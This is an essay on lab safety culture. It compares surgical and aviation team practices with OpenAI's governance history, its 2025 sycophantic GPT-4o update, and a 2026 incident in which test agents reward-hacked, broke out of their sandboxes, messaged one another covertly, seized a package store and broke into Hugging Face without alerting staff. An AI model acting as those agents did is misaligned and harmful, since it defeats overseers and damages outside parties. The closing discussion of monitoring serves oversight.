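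*Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022) covers 300 studies and more than 7 million operations. Only 38% of the studies described how teams went through the checklist. Those studies showed clearer benefits for communication, understanding of the case and safety culture than for complications and deaths. In Norway, by contrast, complications fell but staff survey scores for safety culture did not improve. An AI lab therefore should not assume that a better score on a culture survey means fewer accidents, or that an unchanged score means a new procedure has failed.

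### Training the whole team

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs the country's largest integrated health system, ran a more ambitious programme that began with two months of preparation. Each hospital then closed its operating rooms for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians could take a course together. They learned to challenge one another over risks, recognise warning signs and step back to reassess a situation. They also learned to use checklists to guide a briefing before each operation and a debriefing after it. Most hospitals adapted the checklists to their own specialties, which made them closer to rules that help staff than to rules that merely constrain them. Over the following year, trainers phoned each team four times to coach it and check its progress.

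In *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (2010), Neily, Mills and colleagues compared 74 hospitals that had received team training with 34 that had not yet received it, using data on 182,409 operations. Deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 18% in the trained hospitals (95% confidence interval: 9% to 24%) and by 7% in the others (95% confidence interval: a 20% fall to a 6% rise).

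But the trained hospitals had started with a higher death rate, 17 per 1,000 operations against 15, and both groups finished at 14. The larger fall in the trained hospitals could easily have happened without any training, because a group with an unusually bad year tends to have a more normal one next. Neily and colleagues tried to correct for this by matching hospitals with similar death rates, size and complexity. The fall was then about 50% greater with training than without it, though the plausible range ran from 10% greater to about twice as great.

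Matching cannot remove unmeasured differences between hospitals. Regional directors chose their preferred training dates according to how ready their hospitals were, so the hospitals that trained first may also have had keener leaders. In addition, 32 of the trained hospitals supplied data for a later year than the untrained hospitals did.

Each additional quarter in the training programme was associated with 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations (95% range 0.2 to 1.0), or about two fewer after a full year. Hospitals that held more briefings also had lower death rates. The link between the amount of training and the death rate strengthens the case that training caused the improvement, because a general trend would not normally follow each hospital's starting date. But this evidence is limited because different hospitals supplied the data for each amount of training. Only 14 had a full four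 quarters of training in the year measured, and they were among the earliest to start.

Staff gave examples of problems the briefings had caught in time to fix, such as a patient taking blood thinners or a team needing another implant. In the final interviews, 65% of the trained hospitals reported better teamwork and 47% reported better communication. *Association between implementation of a medical team training program and surgical morbidity* (Young-Xu, Neily and Mills, 2011) found that complications also fell.

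The VA study cannot separate the effects of the training from those of the checklists that came with it. Urbach and colleagues point out that, apart from the original WHO study, the studies that found large effects either combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much longer list covering the patient's whole stay. On this evidence, a lab that adopted only a checklist would leave out the training, which is the more promising part of the programme.

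### How junior pilots learn to challenge a captain

The VA adapted its course from crew resource management (CRM), which airlines developed after several accidents in which someone in the cockpit had noticed the danger. In December 1978, a United Airlines flight circled near Portland, Oregon, while the crew dealt with a landing gear problem. The flight engineer mentioned that fuel was running low, but the captain did not grasp how little time was left. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. Investigators recommended that airlines train captains to involve their crews more in decisions and train other crew members to be more assertive.

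United started a course in crew resource management in 1981, and US regulators later made such training compulsory for airline crews. Junior pilots typically learn to challenge the captain in stages: they state the concern, propose a course of action and, if the captain does not respond and the danger is immediate, take control. Captains learn to ask for objections before they commit themselves, but they keep the final say in normal circumstances. Crews practise this on a full simulated flight in which something goes wrong, then discuss how they worked together.

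Pilots can cite cases where CRM seems to have worked. In 1989 an engine on another United flight broke apart and destroyed the hydraulic systems that moved the aircraft's control surfaces. The crew, helped by an instructor who happened to be aboard, steered by varying the power of the other two engines and crash-landed at Sioux City, Iowa. Of the 296 people aboard, 184 survived, and the captain gave CRM much of the credit. This one case cannot show how the same crew would have acted without the course.

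*Team Training in the Skies* (2001), by Eduardo Salas and colleagues, reviewed 58 evaluations of crew resource management training. Participants generally liked the training, learned from it and changed their behaviour, but the reviewers could not establish whether it made flying safer. Paul O'Connor and colleagues pooled 16 studies in 2008 and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a smaller effect on knowledge. Behaviour in a simulator is better evidence than a questionnaire, though crews may act differently when they know an examiner is watching.

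Fatal airline accidents are so rare that it is hard to measure whether training prevents them. If an airline makes a million flights a year and has one fatal accident every two million flights, researchers would need enough flights for about 50 accidents before the training to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of that rate. That would take a century, followed by another century of flights after the training. Pooling data from several airlines shortens the wait, but the industry also adopted better cockpit warnings and more reliable engines over the same decades, which makes the effect of training hard to separate. For surgery, the same calculation with a starting death rate of 1.5% requires only about 3,300 operations before the change and 3,300 after, close to the number in the first checklist study.

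### What a research team could copy

Surgical teams may go through the same three pauses several times a day. An AI lab starts its largest training runs far less often, and each one differs from the last. But labs repeat some tasks, such as setting up an isolated environment for a test, giving a model access to the internet or letting more staff use an unreleased system. Before each of these, engineers could confirm aloud which networks the model can reach, who is watching it and who can shut it down. Such a checklist would catch things that people know but forget. It would help less with a model that behaves in a way nobody has seen before, because labs have no known precaution to list for that, comparable to giving antibiotics on time in surgery.

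The briefing may therefore transfer better than the checklist. A team can ask each person what worries them about the next step without anyone having listed the hazards in advance. None of the surgical or aviation studies tested this on research teams. A surgical team can usually find out at once whether it has the right patient, whereas researchers often disagree about hazards for good reasons.

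A lab could test its own procedures as the Norwegian study did, by introducing them to one team after another in random order. It would need to count a fairly common fault, such as wrong access settings in a test environment. If 5% of environments had this fault, detecting a halving would take roughly 1,000 environments before the change and 1,000 after it, or more if faults cluster within teams. Someone with no stake in the project should inspect the environments, using the same method throughout, because a team that has just learned to look for faults will report more of them. Counting completed checklists would be easier, but Ontario's hospitals did that and reported nearly perfect completion.

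The training would take more staff time than the paperwork. The VA closed its operating rooms so that surgeons would get the same training as the nurses who might have to interrupt them. A lab would need its most senior researchers to leave their experiments for a day, then practise being told to stop by a recent hire.

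## OpenAI, 2023 to 2025: a written charter and a chief executive's personal standing

OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, but he was back within five days. Many of the people involved have since testified about those days in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival lab and who accused the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. A jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), but the testimony is still the fullest record of a conflict between a lab's formal structure and its chief executive's standing among his staff.

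### Whom the board answered to

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and published a charter in 2018. Its stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It also declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", borrowing the legal term for a duty to put someone else's interests before one's own.

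In a clause that was very unusual for a company, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But the charter didn't name anyone to judge how close a rival was or whether it was careful enough, and it left the details to later agreements, so staff who shared the aim might still be unable to tell when the promise applied.

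In 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money and capped investors' returns. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary through a wholly owned company, as TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* explains. VentureBeat's *OpenAI’s six-member board will decide when we’ve attained AGI* listed the directors shortly before the crisis. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University.

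The outside directors held no equity in OpenAI, so they could make a decision that halved the company's value without losing money themselves. Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 but had no seat on the board. Microsoft's licences did not cover AGI, and the board would decide when OpenAI had built it.

Altman was accountable to the directors, who could dismiss him. The board was much less accountable, because humanity cannot vote out a director, and although state attorneys general supervise charities, they rarely intervene in how one is run.

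### A safety review that the directors could not see

In 2021 OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. Microsoft described it as a step taken well ahead of any regulation. Three reported incidents made OpenAI's directors doubt what Altman told them about it:

- In winter 2022, Altman said the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.
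- Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users in India without the safety board's clearance, and Altman did not tell the directors. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* relays a New Yorker investigation in which OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the test. The breach itself was therefore Microsoft's.
- In 2023, by the account of Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, Altman told her that OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model could skip the safety board. TechYes (2026) reports that she checked with Jason Kwon, a senior company lawyer. Asked under oath whether Altman had told her the truth, she said no.

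The third incident, which involved GPT-4 Turbo, is the most serious, but the evidence for it is thin. Sutskever reported it in a memo to the outside directors. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him in 2025, he said that he got his information from Murati, had not spoken to Kwon, and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". McCauley gave a similar account, but it may also trace back to Murati. That leaves one firsthand witness, Murati, who testified under oath but had grievances about how Altman managed her.

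The directors had no independent way to find out whether staff had followed the procedure. They relied on the chief executive, whom they were supposed to supervise. An internal auditor who reported to the directors could have checked the safety board's records in an afternoon.

### Five days in November

The directors had other complaints. According to Silicon UK, Toner said that they learned about ChatGPT's launch on Twitter and that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. Altman replied that he did not benefit from the fund. Shivon Zilis, another former director, recalled the board's "extreme concern" that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without telling the directors, though she now works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children.

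Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). At the request of the three outside directors, he wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it only to those directors, as a disappearing email, because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he learned of them.

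The board had six directors, so a majority was four. Altman and Brockman were unlikely to vote for their own removal, so the other four all had to agree. On Friday 17 November they dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) gave one reason, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered the board in doing its job, but gave no example.

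Brockman resigned that day. Murati became interim chief executive, then pressed the directors for a fuller justification and wanted Altman back. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that the directors heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup". New Yorker reporters quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16* say Altman ran what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" from his house.

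On Sunday night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. Hours later Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. OpenAI's staff then published a letter telling the board to reinstate the two men and resign. The signatories said they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which they said had promised a job to every OpenAI employee. By Monday evening more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed, including Murati and Sutskever.

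Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat to resign credible. Employees who resign together usually lose their salaries and the equipment they need for their work. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computers and held licences to its models, so the staff could have resumed much of their work there under Altman. The directors would have kept legal control of OpenAI but lost nearly all its staff.

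Late on 21 November the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive, at first without a seat on the board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, became chairman, and the economist Larry Summers joined.

### Was it a bad decision or a badly made one?

Toner and McCauley, who both lost their board seats, stand by the chief executive's dismissal. Toner testified that no single event caused it and that the directors had spoken of "a pattern of behavior", according to Fortune (2026). In 2024 she and McCauley wrote that self-governance of OpenAI's kind "will not suffice" even with every advantage, as quoted in Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*. They reasoned that a board cannot govern if it does not trust the information it has.

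Few of the people who wanted Altman back have argued in public that he was always truthful with the board. They argued mainly about the consequences of removing him. Murati testified that he had been deceptive at times, yet she wanted him to stay because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). During the crisis, the executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be contrary to its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission.

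The charter gave her some support. It said OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build beneficial AGI, so the company's survival was never the goal in itself. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he thought the situation that November was definitely not one of them. The charter offered no test for identifying such circumstances.

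The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of its findings:

- The old board's public statement had accurately described its decision and its reasons.
- The board had acted within its broad discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".
- Concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances had not caused the decision. A loss of trust had.
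- The directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry, without warning key stakeholders and without letting Altman answer their concerns.

Taylor has cited the third finding to argue against Toner, as BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. The finding proves less than he suggests, because directors cannot oversee safety if they cannot trust what they hear about safety reviews. The board that commissioned the review was also created by the deal that brought Altman back, and it published only the summary. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that no board should accept a chief executive who skips a safety review and misleads others about it, even if the model turns out to be safe. Musk's lawyers paid Schizer $1,500 an hour, and his testimony assumed facts that they still had to prove.

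The criticism of the process is harder to answer. Sutskever called it rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience. The directors had a real reason for secrecy, since they feared that Altman would outmanoeuvre them. But they asked employees to accept the removal of a popular leader on the basis of one sentence, and would not explain themselves even to the woman they had chosen to replace him. They also had no ally comparable to the nuclear industry's own institute in the case of Peach Bottom, the plant where operators slept on duty. The institute spelled out its case against the executives there, with the support of every other utility.

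After the review, the board adopted new governance guidelines and a stricter conflict-of-interest policy, and set up an anonymous hotline for staff and contractors. It also appointed three directors with experience running large organisations. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that the directors who arrived after Altman's return lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced.

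### What the staff were loyal to

More than nine in ten employees signed the letter within a day, which takes great cohesion. The letter does not show the source of that cohesion, because employees committed to the mission, loyal to Altman or their colleagues, or concerned about the value of their shares would all have signed it.

Money mattered to some employees. OpenAI was arranging for staff to sell shares at a price that valued the company at up to $90 billion. Some feared losing the chance to sell millions of dollars' worth, according to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, which summarises an Atlantic article based on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees. Microsoft's offer to match their pay reduced the potential loss, but Altman's return would protect the sale itself.

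The most senior signatories seem to have acted out of loyalty to OpenAI and its team rather than personal devotion to Altman, and to have concluded that neither the company nor the team would survive without him. Murati had supplied most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, said he signed to keep the company from being destroyed. Campbell likewise saw Altman's return as the best way to stop OpenAI from disintegrating, according to testimony quoted by SarkariForms. Jan Leike, who led research on controlling future AI systems, publicly called for the board to resign. All four had left by the end of 2024.

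Nobody has comparable evidence about the other 700 or so. Some may have signed because their colleagues already had. Once more than 600 had signed, refusing would have taken some courage, particularly if Altman was likely to return.

### The case for asking nobody's permission

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had co-founded a software company, joined OpenAI six months later, in May 2024, and considered its informality one of its great strengths. He left in the summer of 2025 and then described his time there in *Reflections on OpenAI*, on his site calv.info. When he asked about the plan for the next quarter, colleagues told him there wasn't one. Small groups started projects without asking permission, and others joined them if the work showed promise. His manager thought of each researcher as a "mini-executive".

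OpenAI had three or four prototypes of Codex, its coding agent, in circulation before it chose one to launch. A team of about 17 then built the product in seven weeks. When they needed more engineers, two arrived the next day. French-Owen wrote that leaders rose mainly by having good ideas and carrying them out, and that the company tended to adopt the best ideas. It could change direction almost at once when it learned something new.

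The case for informality in research is serious. Nobody could have known which prototype would work, so letting several compete was probably better than having a committee choose one. It also spread decisions among people who knew the technology. French-Owen rejected the idea that nobody cared about safety. He saw many people working on it, mostly on practical risks such as abuse, self-harm and help with biological weapons, and fewer on the danger of AI systems seeking power.

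He also acknowledged drawbacks. Teams duplicated one another's code, automated tests often broke, and work that researchers considered boring or already solved probably did not get done. Losing a feature is tolerable in exchange for such freedom, but much of safety consists of boring work on problems that people think they have solved, such as checking access settings or cleaning a reactor head.

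OpenAI grew from just over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 during French-Owen's first year, and by the end of it he had been there longer than about 70% of his colleagues. Informal norms pass from person to person, so at that rate each experienced employee had to teach them to two newcomers, who would soon be teaching others. French-Owen noticed that people who had been there longer tended to see OpenAI as a research lab or a nonprofit, while others had quite different goals.

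### Leike's resignation

Leike, who had led the Superalignment team with Sutskever, left in the month French-Owen arrived. OpenAI created the team in July 2023 to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years.

In a public statement on 17 May 2024, Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities for quite some time. He said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and was finding it harder to do its research. He also wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

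Both men may have described the company accurately. French-Owen helped build a product that executives wanted, so people and resources came quickly. Leike's research might not produce results for years, and success would mean that a disaster did not happen. In a company where projects attract staff by looking promising early on, such work needs executives to protect it. Their promise of computing power was supposed to provide that protection, but Leike had no obvious way to make them keep it.

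OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team that month. Later in 2024 it also dissolved the AGI Readiness Team, where Campbell worked. She could have looked for another post at OpenAI, but saw none that would let her continue the work.

People who resign in protest give a one-sided picture, but those who leave on good terms may also have reasons to be kind. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit papers threatened that former employees would lose equity they had already earned unless they signed a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the threat after journalists exposed it. Gwern, in *Is OpenAI OK?*, notes that OpenAI kept the power to stop former employees from selling their shares, and argues that staff could no longer feel safe speaking up. Leike criticised the company anyway, which makes his statement more credible, though it gave few details that outsiders could check.

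### The model that flattered people

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, highly sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear. It praised poor ideas, endorsed users' doubts and encouraged their anger. OpenAI explained how this happened in a review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

1. Engineers train a model with reward signals, scores that make the kinds of answer they favour more common. For this update they added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check, since people often reward agreement.
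2. Automated tests of the new version looked good. None of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.
3. Experienced testers chatted with the model, a step that OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some reported that its behaviour felt slightly off.
4. OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their responses with those of people using the old one. The users seemed to like it.
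5. The company had to choose between good numbers and a few testers' unease. It chose the numbers, and later called this the wrong decision.

The update reached users on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce its flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

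A larger user trial might well have made the mistake worse. The trial was meant to find out what people liked, and they liked being flattered, so more data would only have made the wrong answer look more certain. Only the testers' impressions pointed the other way. The testers were free to object, but OpenAI did not treat their unease as a reason to stop the release. Their informal judgment was right when the formal measurements were wrong, which counts against any plan to make labs safer simply by adding more tests.

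OpenAI then rewrote its procedure. It promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and user trials looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models early and announce even small updates.

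The new rule makes an informal norm official, but it still relies on human judgment rather than a numerical threshold. Somebody has to decide how much unease is enough to act on, and the review did not name that person. OpenAI also did not publish how often its testers had worried about a model that turned out to be fine. If testers worry about most models, managers under pressure to ship will soon learn to overrule them.

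### The board's powers after October 2025

OpenAI wanted to replace its capped-profit structure with ordinary shares. In *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*, it complained that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission, a restriction that had been one of the main safeguards. OpenAI completed a restructuring on 28 October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

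The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company that must pursue a stated mission and consider other people's interests as well as its shareholders'.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | The nonprofit's board governed it | The Group has its own board, and the Foundation appoints all its directors and can replace them at any time |
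| Interests the directors may weigh | The mission came first, and they could not directly consider funders | The mission, shareholders and others, but only the mission on safety and security |
| Deciding that AGI exists | The nonprofit's board | OpenAI declares it, and an independent panel must confirm it |
| The nonprofit's financial interest | Whatever remained after investors reached their caps | 26% of the shares, and more if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years |

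The Foundation can still remove a chief executive, but only through the Group's board, whose directors it can replace if they refuse. The two boards have nearly the same members. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists eleven Foundation directors, including Altman. All of those in place at the restructuring also joined the Group's board except Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee and attends the Group's board meetings without a vote. OpenAI promised that within a year a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board.

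Kolter's committee gained the clearest new power, which is to order safety measures and halt the release of a model, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die*, an interview with Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who campaigned against OpenAI's original plan. Whitmer questions whether its members would have the will to use that power. In Not For Private Gain's *November update*, campaigners compare the old and new structures. They count the charter's promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it among the things that survived, and the nonprofit's governance of AGI among those lost.

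Gioino (2026) reports that OpenAI removed all safety language from its mission statement when it restructured. The nonprofit's tax filings did refer to AI that "safely benefits humanity". But the replacement wording, about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, was already the mission in the 2018 charter, so the change matters less than the new financial incentives.

Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, presented those incentives as an advantage, because the more the company succeeds, the more the Foundation can spend on curing diseases and protecting against AI's risks. The Foundation's shares were worth about $130 billion at the time, so a decision that halved the company's value would cost the Foundation about $65 billion. The outside directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 did not have to consider a loss like that, and Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its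 Wild Spending*, sees little chance that their successors would dismiss him. Employees can still threaten to leave together, as they did in 2023. Current and former staff and outside investors other than Microsoft now own 47% of the Group, so many of the employees who could make that threat would also lose money if the board slowed the company down.

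## OpenAI in 2026: the Hugging Face intrusion and the decisions before it

Less than nine months after OpenAI's restructuring, AI agents that the company was testing broke into Hugging Face. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. Staff had noticed agents breaking their restrictions in late May and had at least three chances to stop the work before the attack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes the agents' actions almost minute by minute. It contains much less about people's decisions, but it gives enough dates to work out who knew what.

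The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI switches off its usual safeguards for this test to find out what a model could do without them. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, with no direct internet access. They could fetch software from an internal package store using a login that OpenAI had given to many of them.

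Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents looked for the answers elsewhere. Engineers call this reward hacking: getting a good score without doing the task as intended. Agents had begun leaving one another notes in the package store during training in May. They found ways to reach the internet from the store, and inferred that Hugging Face might have the solutions to their tests. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

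### From the first sighting to the shutdown

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The report records no response |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to a test in which agents were exchanging messages and moving through the network | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
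| 5 July | After the package store crashed, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control of it | They took it offline, then withdrew the shared login and blocked the known routes |
| 7 July | Leaders in charge of incident response still did not grasp that agents were communicating | Cyber tests resumed |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
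| 19 July | An alert showed unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Login details in the agents' files matched ones stolen from Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face and blocked the test completely |

The team in May could see that agents were breaking a rule, because OpenAI had forbidden the internet access. It probably lacked a reason to treat the breach as urgent and a person to report it to. According to the report, reward hacking is a long-standing problem that affects every leading model, so a researcher might well have treated one more case as routine, which is often how normalisation of deviance starts. A security engineer might have called the same event an intrusion, but it is not clear whether anyone told one. OpenAI has since acknowledged that such behaviour does not always fit its categories for safety or security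 incidents.

The silence in May might also have made the model's behaviour worse. The research model behind most of the attack was being trained while the message board was available. OpenAI later reread the model's reasoning from one training run and found that unauthorised communication stayed about as common throughout the run but became more serious. An early report might therefore have led OpenAI to change the model's training as well as stop a test.

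By 27 June, two weeks before the attack, the responders had traced the alert to agents that were using the package store to communicate with one another and cross the network. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice to carry on. One likely explanation is that the responders were looking for an intruder and may have relaxed too soon when they found an authorised test of hacking ability, in which hacking was expected.

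The people on call diagnosed the activity correctly, and nothing public suggests they were unqualified. A licence would have tested something they could already do. Rehearsing an ambiguous alert, as reactor crews rehearse emergencies, might have helped more. The clearest gap was the lack of a rule, agreed in advance, that a test must stop when agents leave their environment. Without one, stopping the test meant that someone on call had to interrupt their colleagues' work on their own judgment. The report says on-call staff "advised" against a stop but doesn't name who took the advice, so there may also have been no one responsible for the decision.

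Agents had gained administrator control of the package store the day before, on 26 June. OpenAI found out nine days later, and only because the agents had used the store so heavily that it crashed. Within about a day, the responders had rebuilt the store, closed the routes they knew of and told the software's maker about the flaw. This was good security work, but it addressed only part of the problem, because the agents that had found the flaw would be running again on Tuesday.

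Responders had known about the message board since 27 June, but eight days later the leaders in charge of incident response were still unaware of it, because there was no route for passing the information up to them. Similarly, a memo at Babcock & Wilcox that might have prevented the Three Mile Island accident stalled between two departments.

The report does not name who approved the restart on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC. Even a careful review before the restart could easily have missed how they would do it, because nobody at OpenAI knew of the flaws the agents used. But reviewers could have asked whether agents that had just seized control of one system would try again, and kept the tests off until someone had an answer.

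Nobody at OpenAI noticed the attack. When the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it did so as a possible victim. The alert that led to a shutdown came on 19 July at 12:03 Universal Time, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from one of OpenAI's own systems. Stopping everything took longer, and on 29 July staff found one more version of the model running.

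OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) states more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI's account of when the trouble started has also changed. According to Forlini's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), OpenAI staff at a security conference in early August traced the breach back to 7 May. Three weeks later, the technical report gave 20 April as the date when agents first wrote a file to the package store.

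### A warning that reached the executives

*OpenAI'da yapay zeka güvenliği ihmal edildi*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, reports that The New York Times examined emails in which two employees had warned senior executives that OpenAI was not properly supervising its newest models during tests. Executives told staff to finish the tests as fast as possible so that the models could launch on time. The two employees said no additional safeguards followed.

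The reporting route worked in this case because the message reached people who could act on it. But the two employees had no prior agreement, of the kind Kroll and colleagues describe, that their concern would settle the matter. Executives had to weigh a general worry against a specific launch date.

The emails are better evidence than later recollections because the employees wrote them without knowing that a newspaper would report them. But they do not show that the safeguards the two wanted would have caught the message board. California's lawsuit also accuses OpenAI of ignoring warning signs. Asked about the suit on stage in November, Sam Altman said the company obviously disagreed with the state's description, according to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026).

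### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, into its offices for six days to study the agents' behaviour, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). Their analysis is 91 pages long and OpenAI's own is 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but METR estimated that about 1,200 exchanged messages and that about 700 of these joined the attack.

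Only a handful of the 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Some asked other agents what was allowed. One noted that the attack was outside its task, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Human organisations rely on the chance that somebody in a large group will object. If 700 people knew they were breaking into another company, at least one would very likely tell a manager. But these 700 agents ran on only two models, so they provided fewer than 700 independent judgments. A lab that uses agents to check other agents may have much less redundancy than it would expect from the number of agents.

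METR's figures have limits, which Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) summarises. There were a great many records, some activity left no trace in them, and the investigators used other AI agents to help read them. The finding that no agent alerted staff is still probably correct, because someone at OpenAI would presumably have noticed an alert.

In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) has a more basic objection to OpenAI's account: it contains no reasoning from employees and almost none from the models. METR did quote the models, so outsiders can read how some agents justified the attack, but not why someone decided on 27 June to let the test continue. The reasons for that decision matter more for judging whether rules or training would have helped.

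### A rule for stopping

OpenAI's report ends with a plan to centralise its response to incidents. The company will set out which behaviours staff must escalate, how severe each one is, how warnings from monitors or employees reach the responders, and which teams must take part. It will also clarify who decides to pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. The planned rules closely match what was missing between May and July. OpenAI still had to write them, which suggests that it had none in June, or only vague ones.

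The most concrete change concerns the monitoring of models' chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts:

1. A monitor reads the reasoning and the actions of agents and looks for signs such as deception or attempts to get round security.
2. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment.
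3. If staff cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.
4. OpenAI is also building a system to end a test automatically if nobody answers.

Under the third step, staff need a reason to continue testing, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop. Nuclear plants' emergency procedures have followed the same principle since Three Mile Island. If this rule had applied to the alert of 19 July, the tests would have stopped by about 13:03, before agents began reading the stored secrets at 14:43.

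OpenAI says its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But responders learned about the message board two weeks before the breach and the test continued anyway, so a duty to act on alarms matters much more than an earlier alarm. OpenAI's claim is also less reassuring because the company expanded the monitor after it knew what to look for.

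Whether staff keep obeying the rule will depend on how many false alarms they get. If a lab runs a million agent sessions a week and its monitor wrongly flags one in 10,000, staff will get 100 false alarms a week, or about 14 a day. They will have half an hour to prove that nothing is wrong each time, and as they tire, they will start to check less carefully.

OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the investigation and the repairs. The committee's power to halt releases didn't help because nobody planned to release the research model. The committee could also order safety measures, but someone would first have had to tell it about the message board.

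### Robinson's case for redundancy

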